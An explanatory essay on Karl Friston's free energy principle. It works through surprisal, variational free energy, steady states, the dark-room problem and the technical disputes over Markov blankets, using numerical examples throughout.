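# The free energy principle as a theory of self-maintaining agents, and what it says about agency in artificial systems

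## What the free energy principle claims and the ideas it uses

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of things that persist, including cells, brains, whole animals and perhaps much else. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, began it as a theory of the brain in the mid-2000s and has broadened it since. In its general form, it is the claim that one can describe any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Such a system looks as if it holds beliefs about the world outside it and acts to keep its sensations close to what those beliefs predict. If that is right, any system that persists has something resembling perception and purpose, and a physical description of a system might be enough to tell whether it is an agent.

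People disagree sharply about how much of the free energy principle to believe. Maxwell Ramstead, a proponent who co-wrote some of its technical papers, describes the dispute in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026). He reports that adherents rank the principle with Darwin's theory of natural selection, while detractors see a messy body of work that explains data after the fact. He lists immunology, narrative psychology and artificial intelligence among the fields that have taken it up, but concedes that in some respects it has yet to live up to the hype.

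Some of the disagreement is over words. "Belief", "surprise" and "inference" have technical senses here that imply much less than the everyday ones. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) use "belief" to mean only a probability density. A thermometer could have a belief in this sense, because the belief is not a thought that somebody has.

### Surprisal, beliefs and free energy

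For a coin or a die, a probability distribution gives each possible state a number between zero and one. For a quantity that varies smoothly, such as temperature, the probability of any exact value is zero, so one needs a probability density instead. This is a curve over the possible values, and the area under it between 18 and 20 degrees is the probability of a temperature in that range.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, −ln p, measured in nats. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0, a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of about 0.693, and a one-in-a-thousand event has a surprisal of about 6.9. For a continuous variable, p is the height of the density curve, which can exceed 1, so surprisal can be negative. Friston often shortens the word to "surprise", which misleads people because surprisal is not a feeling. The average surprisal of a distribution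 is its entropy, which measures how widely the distribution spreads.

Suppose a room is warm with probability 0.7 and cold with probability 0.3. A sensor reads "high" with probability 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.2 if it is cold; otherwise it reads "low". These numbers define a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden causes (the state of the room) and the observations they produce (the readings). Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.63 for "warm and high", 0.07 for "warm and low", 0.06 for "cold and high" and 0.24 for "cold and low".

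Suppose the sensor reads "high". The model gives that reading a total probability of 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69, so the reading's surprisal is −ln 0.69 = 0.371 nats. The Bayesian posterior is the probability of each cause given the observation. The posterior for warm is 0.63 / 0.69 = 0.913, up from 0.7 before the reading.

Both results took a sum over every possible cause. With two causes that is trivial, but thirty yes-or-no causes already make more than a billion combinations. So statisticians often give up on the exact posterior and work with an approximate belief, a distribution q over the causes, which they adjust until it lies close to the posterior. Their usual yardstick for "close" is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

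D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s) ]

The sum is over the causes s. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

Variational free energy is the surprisal of an observation o plus the divergence of the belief from the posterior:

F = −ln p(o) + D( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) )

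Since the divergence is never negative, F never falls below the surprisal. It is an upper bound. Written like this it also looks useless, because it contains exactly the two quantities that were too hard to compute. But a little algebra turns the same number into

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ]

and this form needs only the belief and the generative model. The sum that remains is an average under q, and anyone who picks a simple enough form for q can keep it cheap. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, traces the trick to Richard Feynman's work on quantum physics. Machine learning researchers use it with the sign flipped, under the name "evidence lower bound". Despite the name, variational free energy is a quantity of information and has no direct connection with the energy that a battery or a meal supplies.

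In the room example, suppose the belief is 50:50 and the sensor reads "high". Then F is 0.945 nats, of which 0.371 is surprisal and 0.574 is divergence. Changing the belief to the exact posterior removes the divergence and lowers F to 0.371, the lowest value any belief can give.

Then the reading drops to "low" while the belief is still 0.913 for warm, and free energy jumps to 2.257. The table shows the whole sequence, rounded to three places.

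| Reading | Belief in "warm" | Surprisal | Divergence | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.500 | 0.371 | 0.574 | 0.945 |
| high | 0.913 | 0.371 | 0 | 0.371 |
| low | 0.913 | 1.171 | 1.085 | 2.257 |
| low | 0.226 | 1.171 | 0 | 1.171 |

Revising the belief to the new posterior, 0.226, lowers F from 2.257 to 1.171. No change of belief can lower it further, because 1.171 is the surprisal of "low", so any further fall requires a different reading. If something switches on a heater before the belief has changed, and the sensor returns to "high", F falls from 2.257 to 0.371. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, identify these two ways of lowering F with perception, in which a system changes the distribution it encodes, and action, in which it changes how it samples its environment.

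"High" has the lower surprisal only because this model makes it the more likely reading. If the model gave warmth a probability of 0.1, "low" would have a probability of 0.73, and opening a window would lower the surprisal. The model's probabilities are therefore both predictions and the standard for what counts as a good outcome. F also doesn't distinguish between heating the room and holding a match to the sensor, since it depends only on the reading and the belief. Any attempt to derive purposes from F has to deal with both facts.

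### Motion, noise and four groups of states

Nothing in that example moves by itself. A theory of persistence needs equations of motion, and Friston takes his from physics. A random dynamical system is a set of variables that change partly by rule and partly by chance. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start from this equation:

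dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is the state of the system, meaning the values of all its variables. The flow, f(x), is the average rate of change when the system is in that state, and ω is a random fluctuation. For the temperature of an unheated room, the flow is the steady drift towards the outdoor temperature, and the fluctuations come from draughts. Friston and his co-authors treat the fluctuations as everything that varies too fast to follow. They assume that the fluctuations have a bell-shaped distribution because the sum of many small independent effects has that shape.

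Because of the noise, nobody can predict the system's exact path, but each state still has a probability at any given moment. In many systems these probabilities eventually stop changing, even though the system keeps fluctuating. The unchanging distribution is called the steady-state density. In the systems that *Life as we know it* describes, it equals the share of time the system spends in each state over the long run.

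A steady-state density connects the statistics to the physics because it assigns every state of a physical system a probability, and therefore a surprisal, without anyone writing down a model of rooms and sensors. In the 2013 argument, this density, taken over the system and its surroundings together, *is* the generative model. When Friston says that a cell models its world, he means that the long-run statistics of the cell and its surroundings have a certain form. The cell need not contain a map or a set of equations. Some advocates phrase the principle in ways that make this easy to miss, and a reader who misses it will take the principle to be a much bolder claim than it is.

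Describing a system and its surroundings requires dividing up the variables, and Friston uses four groups. External states belong to the surroundings and internal states to the inside of the system. Sensory states carry influence inwards, and active states carry it outwards. In his example of a cell, the internal states are those of the cell's interior, the sensory states are those of the membrane's surface, and the active states include those of the actin filaments, protein fibres that give the cell its shape and move it. For a brain, the sensory group might include the receptors of the eyes and skin, and the active group might include the muscles.

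External states affect sensory states, which affect internal states, which affect active states, which affect external states again. Internal and external states influence each other only through the sensory and active states, a condition called sparse coupling. The principle also uses a statistical condition called a Markov blanket, which means that once one knows the sensory and active states, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones.

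### From the cortex to every "thing"

The principle began as a far more specific theory in ordinary neuroscience, with a mechanism and measurements that bear on it. In *A theory of cortical responses*, Friston (2005) set out to explain the electrical responses that stimuli evoke in the brain. He assumed that the sensory brain had evolved to infer the causes of its inputs. He proposed that an evoked response is the trace of the cortex reducing the free energy that a stimulus induces, and that learning changes the connections between neurons to reduce free energy averaged over all the stimuli a brain meets. One of the findings he wanted to explain was the mismatch negativity, an electrical response to an odd item in a run of repeated ones.

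Friston, Kilner and Harrison added action a year later and presented the two-way adjustment of belief and sampling as characteristic of living systems in general. By 2010 Friston was proposing the principle as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain. The argument in those years was roughly that an organism survives only within a narrow range of states, so it has to keep its average surprisal low. It cannot compute surprisal, but it can evaluate free energy, which is never smaller than surprisal, so it minimises free energy instead. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) calls this phase intuitive and heuristic, and dates the start of a second, more formal phase to 2013.

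In 2013, *Life as we know it* reversed the direction of the argument. As Friston describes it, the earlier reasoning was that systems which fail to minimise free energy cannot exist, so biological systems must minimise it. He found this somewhat tautological and argued instead that any system that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy. The new version applies to any random dynamical system that has a Markov blanket and settles into stable long-run statistics, so it gives no special place to brains or evolution. To illustrate it, he simulated a "primordial soup" of small units with short-range forces between them and looked for the four groups of states in the result. The word "appear" makes the claim much easier to defend and leaves open whether anything in the system carries out an inference.

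Friston (2019) presents the broadest version of the theory in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, which attempts to cover every "thing" that can be told apart from other things. He describes the attempt as tongue in cheek. In this account, things consist of the boundaries of smaller things, which are themselves composed in the same way. He zooms from a solar system to a planet, a city, its commuters, their brains and the cells in those brains, with a Markov blanket at each level. He also derives quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as special cases of the same starting equation. In a footnote he calls the monograph long and over-inclusive, and explains that he wrote it partly to teach himself.

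Later papers simplify the argument. *Made simpler but not too simple*, by Friston, Da Costa and co-authors, calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and considers this a strength. Biologists usually ask what things must do in order to exist. The paper presents the principle as the reverse, starting from the assumption that things exist and working out what they must do. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) makes a larger technical change. It assigns probabilities to whole paths through time instead of to momentary states, and no longer assumes that a steady state exists. Objections to steady states therefore apply directly to the 2013 and 2019 versions, but need a new argument to apply to this one. Ramstead and co-authors (2023) call the principle a modelling method, not a metaphysical claim about what things really are. On their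 account, it stipulates a definition of a "thing" and supplies tools for describing whatever fits that definition.

Over these eighteen years, the claim has become broader and less informative. It started as a proposal about what neurons do, became an argument about what organisms have to do, and ended as a way of describing anything that meets a mathematical definition. All three versions have the same name, which makes it easy to overlook that evidence for the first is not evidence for the last.

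### The principle, the method and the brain hypothesis

Three different ideas travel under the heading of free energy, and much of the literature slides between them.

The free energy principle is the general claim about things that persist. Friston, Da Costa and their co-authors compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to work out the path of a ball but doesn't explain how to throw one. On their account, the free energy principle is not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. Such a theory requires a specific generative model of a specific system, which can then be tested against data.

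Researchers who use active inference as a method write down an explicit generative model of an agent's situation, including the observations that the agent treats as likely for itself. They then compute the agent's actions by minimising free energy, usually with a forward-looking score called expected free energy. They can use the method to build a robot or to fit a model to a patient's choices. Whether it works well is an engineering or statistical question, and a good robot would not show that the free energy principle holds for bacteria. The term can be confusing because Friston's *Life as we know it* also uses "active inference" for the behaviour that every system with the right sort of boundary appears to show, whether or not anyone has programmed it.

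Predictive coding is the hypothesis that higher regions of the cortex send predictions down to lower ones, the lower regions send back only the errors, and the higher regions revise their estimates to shrink those errors. In *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026), the basic rule is that an estimate changes by a learning rate times the prediction error. If the estimate is 20, the input is 22 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 20.2. With suitable assumptions about the noise, repeating this update is a way of reducing free energy, which connects the hypothesis to the principle. Predictive coding is older than the principle. Millidge and his co-authors trace it to a signal-compression technique that other researchers had applied to the brain by 1982, long before Friston related it to variational inference.

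The hypothesis could also be false even if the principle is true, because a brain that used some other scheme would still be a persisting thing with a boundary. Whether the hypothesis is true remains an open question. *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors* (2026), an essay on circuits in the primate cortex, uses predictive coding to organise its questions but takes no position on whether cortical hierarchies implement it in its classical form, in some hybrid form or not at all. Brain recordings cited in support of the free energy principle are therefore at most evidence about the hypothesis.

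### The chain of claims

Put together from the papers of 2013 to 2023, the route from persistence to agency has five links.

1. A thing that persists has characteristic states, or characteristic paths, to which it keeps. These are by definition the probable ones, so the thing looks as if it avoids surprising states.
2. A thing that is distinct from its surroundings has a boundary of sensory and active states. Given the state of that boundary, inside and outside are statistically independent.
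3. For each state of the boundary there is a most likely internal state and also a probability distribution over external states. The function that pairs them, the synchronisation map, allows an observer to read the internal state as a belief about the outside, and changes in it as the lowering of variational free energy.
4. The active states then look like the choices of something that weighs expected cost against expected information.
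5. In some systems, which Friston calls strange particles, actions affect the internal states only through the senses. One can read such a system as inferring its own actions as well as the world, and Friston and his co-authors suggest that this may be the right description of agents.

Each link has its own assumptions. Millidge and his co-authors take the first link as an axiom, starting from a system that has a steady state without asking how it got there. In the path-based version, the descriptions in the fourth and fifth links apply to systems large enough for the random fluctuations to average out. A link may also hold mathematically without being useful for understanding a cell or a person.

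Friston and others also claim that the chain explains behaviour rather than merely redescribing it, and that an organism's staying alive consists in keeping its surprisal low. Engineers hope that agents designed according to the chain will explore and plan better than other agents. The most ambitious use would be to apply the chain to a machine that nobody designed this way, such as a trained neural network, to determine whether it is an agent and what its goals are. That would require the boundary and the probabilities to be facts about the machine, not choices made by the person describing it.

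## Why persisting is said to mean avoiding surprise

A healthy person's core temperature stays within about a degree of 37 °C. Blood sugar, acidity and salt stay within similarly narrow ranges, and a person who strays far outside any of them soon dies. Most ways of arranging the same molecules would not be alive, and heat, wear and accident keep pushing the body towards those arrangements. The first step in Friston's argument restates these facts in terms of surprisal.

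1. An organism that stays alive spends nearly all its time in a small set of states.
2. Anyone who recorded how often it was in each state would therefore give those few a high probability and the rest a low one.
3. A high probability is a low surprisal, and entropy is surprisal averaged over time.
4. So an organism that resists dispersal, in the sense of keeping to few states, has a low average surprisal.

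Suppose we divide body temperature into four bands. A body that spends 97% of its time in one band and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17 nats. A body that spends equal time in all four has an entropy of 1.39 nats.

The first step is a biological claim, and the others follow from the definitions of probability, surprisal and entropy. The argument also moves quickly from the states of a body to its sensations, which are what an organism can monitor. A person who cannot feel pain may have unsurprising sensations while their hand burns, so low sensory surprisal protects the body only if sensations accurately reflect its condition.

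### The drift towards probable states

The formal version starts from the equation of motion dx/dt = f(x) + ω and assumes a steady-state density p(x). Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, then write the flow as

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇(−ln p(x))

The last part, −ln p(x), is the surprisal of the state x. One can picture it as a landscape with valleys at the probable states. The gradient, ∇, gives the uphill direction and the steepness of the slope. Γ is the strength of the random fluctuations (their covariance is 2Γ), and the term with −Γ moves the system downhill, towards more probable states. Q is an antisymmetric matrix, so multiplying the gradient by it gives a direction at right angles to the gradient. The Q term, called the solenoidal flow, therefore carries the system along the contours of the landscape without moving it up or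 down.

A pendulum in a viscous fluid fits the formula. Suppose the fluid is thick enough that the pendulum creeps back to the vertical instead of swinging, and small random knocks disturb it. If it returns at 0.5 degrees per second for each degree of tilt, and Γ is 2 degrees squared per second, its steady-state density is a bell curve around the vertical with a variance of 2 / 0.5 = 4 degrees squared. At a tilt of 3 degrees, the surprisal has a slope of 3 / 4 = 0.75 nats per degree. Multiplying this by Γ gives a drift of 1.5 degrees per second towards the vertical, which matches the assumed return speed of 0.5 × 3.

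With only one variable there can be no Q, since there is nothing to circulate around. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) illustrates the circulation with cream stirred into coffee. Mixed cream can have the same distribution whether or not the spoon keeps moving, but only the moving spoon produces a circulation, which makes the steady state a nonequilibrium one. Random fluctuations balance the downhill part of the flow. The same work attributes this balance to the circulation, which can't be right, because motion along a contour doesn't undo motion down a slope. In the pendulum, the knocks spread the tilts out exactly as fast as the drift gathers them in, and if the knocks stopped, the pendulum would come to rest. So at a steady state the average surprisal stays constant, equal to the entropy of the density, rather than falling.

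The claim that a system drifts towards its probable states is strictly true only when Q is constant. In *Made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues subtract a correction term, Λ, which matters when Q differs from state to state. At the peak of the density the gradient is zero, so any flow there comes from Λ and carries the system away from its most probable state.

Gravity, drag and the knocks determine the density, and the decomposition then rewrites the flow in terms of that density. The vertical is unsurprising because the pendulum keeps returning to it, not the reverse. The same applies to a cell. Friston, Da Costa and Parr acknowledge this, describing the steady state as something they assume "stipulatively".

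The formula does not even require a system to resist dispersal. Smoke that has filled a sealed room has reached a steady state by dispersing as far as it can. Friston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, at this stage, their formalism covers steady states of both high and low entropy. They add low entropy as a condition later, to pick out the kind of self-organisation that biologists care about. The formal argument therefore makes an extra assumption that organisms stay within narrow limits, which is the fact the informal argument started from.

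We would still have to discover which density a particular organism has, how narrow that density is, and what combination of sweating, shivering, eating and excreting keeps it that way. Millidge and colleagues suggest thinking of the density as the organism's phenotype, the recognisable pattern that persists. But they also give two lifeless examples of such steady states, the rolling currents in a fluid heated from below and the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a chemical mixture oscillates. If living things differ from these in kind, the difference has to come from a later step in the argument.

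### Nats and joules

Thermodynamic free energy is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy. At constant temperature, it sets the maximum work the system can do, and it is measured in joules. Variational free energy got its name because it has the same form, an average "energy" minus an entropy. But its "energy" is a negative log probability, and it is measured in nats.

Friston and colleagues say that the two are not the same kind of quantity. The entropy in the variational version is that of a belief about external states, which differs from the entropy of the internal states. They say that minimising variational free energy raises the entropy of the belief and usually reduces that of the internal states.

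Confusing variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy gives the wrong picture of life, because a body that has reached its minimum of thermodynamic free energy is dead and at room temperature. Living things stay well above that minimum by eating or by capturing light. *It is useful to analyze correlation graphs* (2022), a reply to commentaries on research into how organisms adapt under stress, reports one commentator's view that the two quantities are inversely related in living systems, in that lowering variational free energy goes with building up and maintaining physical structure. This is an observation from modelling practice and is far from being a law.

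Some writers nevertheless conflate the thermodynamic and variational claims about persistence. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) begins with Ilya Prigogine's theory of dissipative structures, according to which ordered patterns can persist as long as energy flows through them. It then presents Friston's principle as the formal account of how such systems persist, and calls minimising variational free energy a "physical necessity" for any system that does. The thermodynamic claim is sound, since an organism needs a constant influx of energy to hold its steady state, as Millidge and colleagues also point out. But the equation for variational free energy has no terms for food or heat, so an organism's need for energy can't establish that it must minimise variational free energy.

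"Dissipating free energy" makes sense for thermodynamic free energy. A muscle, for example, uses up the capacity for work stored in sugar and gives off heat. For variational free energy, "dissipating" can only mean "lowering". When the 50:50 belief about the warm room became the exact posterior, free energy fell by 0.574 nats, but this quantity is not conserved, so the lost nats did not go anywhere else. Confusingly, the literature also calls the −Γ part of the flow "dissipative". There the word means that this part moves toward lower surprisal. It implies heat only in a physical model with forces and a temperature.

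There are real theorems that link information to work. *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium* (2011) considers a system in contact with a heat bath and shows that its free energy exceeds the equilibrium value by the temperature times an amount of information. That information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the system's actual distribution from its equilibrium distribution. *The Hot Bit I* (2013) proves the matching result for systems with finitely many states:

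available free energy = kT × D(actual ‖ equilibrium)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose a one-bit memory would be equally likely to hold either value at equilibrium. If its value is known, it has a divergence of 0.693 nats and so can yield about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. *Information free energy for nonequilibrium states* (2012) introduces a free energy that also covers nonequilibrium steady states, which are closer to an organism's situation.

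The conversion factor kT can't be applied directly to variational free energy, even though that also contains a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The theorems compare two distributions over the same system's own physical states, whereas variational free energy compares a belief about something outside the system with the correct posterior. Multiplying the 0.574 nats by kT gives a number of joules, but that number doesn't measure work stored in the sensor or the room. Connecting the two would require a further account of how the organism's matter encodes its beliefs and how much energy it takes to change them. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for processing a bit of information, but the minimum is the same whether the bit is part of a good inference or a bad one.

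### The dark room

If organisms avoid surprising sensations, a dark, silent, empty room should suit them very well. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between an information theorist (Christopher Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

Thornton worries that surprisal depends on whose probabilities one uses. If a theorist may give an agent whatever model makes its behaviour unsurprising, then "agents minimise surprise" is true by definition. If the probabilities are instead the frequencies of raw sensations, the claim has content, but it wrongly predicts that every animal will seek out the nearest dark room.

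Friston replies that the relevant quantity is average surprisal *given a model*, which he writes H(s | m), and not the entropy of the sensations alone, H(s). In a permanently dark room H(s) is zero because nothing varies. But if a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 at any moment, each dark moment has a surprisal of 3.0 nats. The average would be only 0.2 nats in a world that really was dark 5% of the time, so the creature should leave the room. Animals that have evolved to live in caves have a different model and should stay. Later defenders often treat this reply as settling the matter. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark room a "misapprehension" about the meaning of "surprise".

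By the same arithmetic, though, the creature's average surprisal would fall further, to 0.05, if it could arrange for permanent light. For a fixed model, average surprisal is lowest when the creature stays in the single most expected state, so the reply only replaces the dark room with a more comfortable one. Friston answers that models formed in a changing world must include wandering through many sensory states, which makes staying put surprising. That gets the creature moving, but its wandering now depends on its expecting to wander.

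Thornton presses the point by imagining four camera robots at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, and they differ only in how they assign probabilities to pixels. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The last one works out that there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. The robot that expects blobs looks like a strong candidate by that measure, but it would be a poor choice for filming football, and a sensible designer would judge the robots by their footage instead.

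Clark is more sympathetic, but he objects that somebody has to specify the niche and the period over which to average. Friston insists that the principle determines both and picks out one optimal agent for each environment. When Clark points out that a wood has many kinds of inhabitant, Friston suggests ranking them by the entropy of their sensations, which would presumably place a hibernating dormouse above a fox. Friston also accepts that minimum surprise, taken alone, is a tautology: "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently". He thinks free energy, the bound on surprisal, provides the explanation by showing how creatures stay in those states and why they need perception to do it.

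Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), reopened the argument by challenging predictive processing, the psychological theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors of prediction. They first reject the answer that hunger would drive a person out, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable: it gets steadily worse until the person dies. They then compare the reply that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it "self-reinforcing". Noam Chomsky had objected that such a claim is either false or so loose that it fits any behaviour. Sun and Firestone make the same complaint about self-prediction, which could equally explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still.

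In *Controlled Optimism*, one of two replies, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that the predictions that drive action are optimistic. The body still expects adequate glucose during a famine because evolution has built that expectation into its structure, and the mismatch makes the animal forage. They hold that the theory is testable because, once a researcher specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, the organism's behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

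In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues appeal to curiosity instead. Leaving the room raises prediction error now but gains information that lowers it later, a trade-off they formalise with expected free energy. This is hard to reconcile with Friston's 2012 claim that minimising free energy at every moment also minimises its long-run average. If that were true in general, an agent would never need to accept more error now to have less later. Seth and his co-authors say their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry.

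Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond that people would still want to leave the dark room even if a nutrient drip and a thermostat made every bodily expectation come true. One could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the person wants, and the theory was supposed to do without separate desires. They also point to pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash along, but if predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, the expectation should lead to more drinking. On curiosity, they ask whether people are supposed to minimise error over a day, a lifetime, or the history of the species.

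Whether "such rooms are surprising for creatures like us" explains anything depends on where the model comes from. If the model is the steady-state density, as in the 2013 argument, then "dark rooms are surprising for humans" means that humans are seldom in dark rooms, so the reply only restates the fact it was meant to explain. It also isn't obvious that humans are seldom in dark rooms, since most people sleep in one.

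The free energy principle could explain why an animal leaves a dark room if someone fixed the animal's model without relying on that behaviour. A physiologist might measure the glucose level at which an animal starts to search for food, and use it to predict when the animal will leave a comfortable burrow. The prediction could fail, so it has content. But it would depend mostly on the measured threshold, and an older theory of set points would predict much the same. The philosopher Colin Klein, commenting on the exchange, makes a related point by analogy with linguistics, where a theory of syntax can fit all the sentences that speakers accept and still be wrong about how speakers produce them. Friston is right that the dark room is not a counterexample to the free energy principle, but we still need an explanation of why people leave it.

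### Growth, ageing and death

A steady-state density doesn't change over time, but a tadpole becomes a frog, a child learns to read, and every organism eventually dies. If the density is taken literally, as the share of time an animal's matter spends in each state over the long run, almost all the probability falls on states in which the animal is dead, and its whole life would count as a brief and very surprising departure from them.

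Defenders reply that the steady state is relative to a timescale. Friston and colleagues claim only that if a thing exists over some period, its density does not change *over that period*. *Information and Self-Organization II* allows that life may maintain a steady state at either of two levels, the individual organism or the evolving lineage.

The steady-state formula works well for some variables. Body temperature recovers from a disturbance in hours, while ageing takes decades, so an adult's temperature has a nearly constant distribution over a month or two. Mathematicians use a similar idea, the quasi-stationary distribution, to study populations that are certain to die out eventually. It describes which states a system tends to be in, given that it has not died out yet. If death is rare enough over the period being studied, the steady-state formula should be a fair approximation.

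The argument works much less well for development and learning. The period used to define which states are probable has to be long enough for the organism to visit its usual states many times, yet short enough that those states don't change. No such period includes a tadpole's change into a frog. During the weeks when the tadpole's probability density is roughly constant, having legs is extremely improbable, yet it grows them. Extending the period to its whole life makes legs probable, but the tadpole then passes through each stage only once and never settles into a distribution. Treating the whole lineage as the system restores the repetition, but then the population of frogs persists rather than the individual tadpole.

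The choice of period also affects the purpose the theory assigns to an organism. If an organism appears to seek its probable states, then a tadpole studied for a week seems to aim at remaining a tadpole. Clark's objection about the dark room therefore also applies here, since the equations hold for any period over which the density is steady and don't determine which one to use. Friston's later path-based version avoids this problem because it drops the steady state, and growing legs can be part of a probable path.

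## The boundary between a system and its surroundings

Most of what happens outside a cell can affect its interior only by acting on the membrane or passing through it. The second link in Friston's chain is the corresponding statistical claim that, given the state of the boundary, the inside carries no further information about the outside. The third link, the interpretation of internal states as beliefs, starts from this separation.

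The claim runs together two conditions. Sparse coupling is a condition on influences. It requires that the rates of change of external and sensory states don't depend on internal states, and that the rates of change of internal and active states don't depend on external states. A Markov blanket is a condition on probabilities. If η stands for the external states, μ for the internal states and b for the sensory and active states together, it requires that

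p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Checking the condition on influences requires the equations of motion, whereas checking the condition on probabilities requires only the long-run statistics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that Friston had used the name "Markov blanket" for both. In his 2013 paper, Friston stated the condition on influences and described it as formalising the Markov blanket. In his 2019 monograph, he stated the condition on probabilities and claimed that it followed from the condition on influences. Biehl and his co-authors proved that neither condition implies the other.

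### Three variables in a row

Let y be the outdoor temperature, b the temperature of a thick wall and x the temperature of the room behind it, each measured as a departure from its average. Ignore the little heat that flows back outwards, and suppose that

dy/dt = −y + noise

db/dt = −b + y + noise

dx/dt = −x + b + noise

The three noise sources are independent, each with a covariance of 2. The outdoors affects the room only through the wall, and the room doesn't affect the outdoors at all, so sparse coupling holds.

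At the steady state, y has a variance of 1 and b has a variance of 1.5. The covariances are 0.5 between y and b, 0.875 between b and x, and 0.25 between y and x. For bell-shaped distributions like these, two variables are independent given a third exactly when their covariance given the third is zero. Here it is

0.25 − (0.875 × 0.5) / 1.5 = −0.042

The wall is therefore not a Markov blanket, because the room's temperature also reflects the wall's past temperatures. The wall can be at its average temperature while the room is either warm or cool. A warm room suggests that the wall was recently warmer and has since cooled, so the outdoors is probably a little colder than usual. Someone who already knows the wall's present temperature can still learn something about the weather from the room.

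The leftover dependence varies greatly with the strength and direction of the influences. The table gives the covariance of x and y before and after fixing b. In the last row, the outdoors and the wall affect each other equally strongly, as do the wall and the room.

| Strength of influence | Direction | Covariance of x and y | Covariance given b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one way | 0.25 | −0.042 |
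| 0.5 | one way | 0.063 | −0.0035 |
| 0.1 | one way | 0.0025 | −0.000006 |
| 0.5 | both ways | 0.5 | 0 |

When all influences run equally in both directions and the noise is the same everywhere, the system is at equilibrium, and a missing influence always means a missing dependence. The two conditions therefore coincide in a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature. In systems held away from equilibrium, which include all living things, one can hold without the other.

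Biehl and colleagues used four variables, one for each of Friston's groups. In their first counterexample, every influence that sparse coupling permits has a strength of −2/3 and every other influence is zero. The inside and outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active states are fixed. In the second, the permitted influences are −1/2, and the inside and outside also influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08. They chose that value so that the effects cancel, which makes the sensory and active states an exact Markov blanket despite the direct influence between inside and outside.

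The mistaken inference is understandable because Markov blankets come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run between variables and never form a loop. In these networks, the arrows alone determine a variable's blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the intuitions behind Friston's blankets to these loop-free models. In a dynamical system, an arrow from y to b means that y now affects b a moment later, so a diagram of influences leaves out time. Friston and colleagues, replying to Biehl, agree that Pearl's rule doesn't carry over directly to influences in such a system. They also grant that neither condition implies the other, and restrict the free energy principle to systems that meet both.

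### How common blankets are

Given that concession, the scope of the principle depends on how many systems meet both conditions. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) investigates this in the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium. Every variable relaxes towards its average at the same rate, receives the same amount of noise, and depends weakly and linearly on some of the others. The paper expands the steady-state statistics in powers of the strength of this coupling and looks for dependence between inside and outside.

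To first order in the strength of the influences between variables, the inside and the outside are independent given the boundary. At second order, a dependence appears when a single boundary variable influences both the inside and the outside, and its size is proportional to the product of the two influences. This dependence disappears if the products cancel, or if the influences form a one-way loop from the outside to the senses, the inside, the actions and back to the outside. Even this loop generally loses its Markov blanket when the influences are strong enough for higher-order terms to matter.

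Aguilera and his co-authors conclude that the conditions hold only in a very narrow range of parameters. This is right for exact blankets, but approximate ones are much easier to obtain. With one variable in each group and pulls of 0.1, the second-order formula gives a remaining correlation of only about 0.005 between inside and outside. However, weak pulls also leave the inside with little information about the outside. In the third row of the table, the wall is almost a perfect blanket, but the room's temperature is nearly useless as a guide to the weather.

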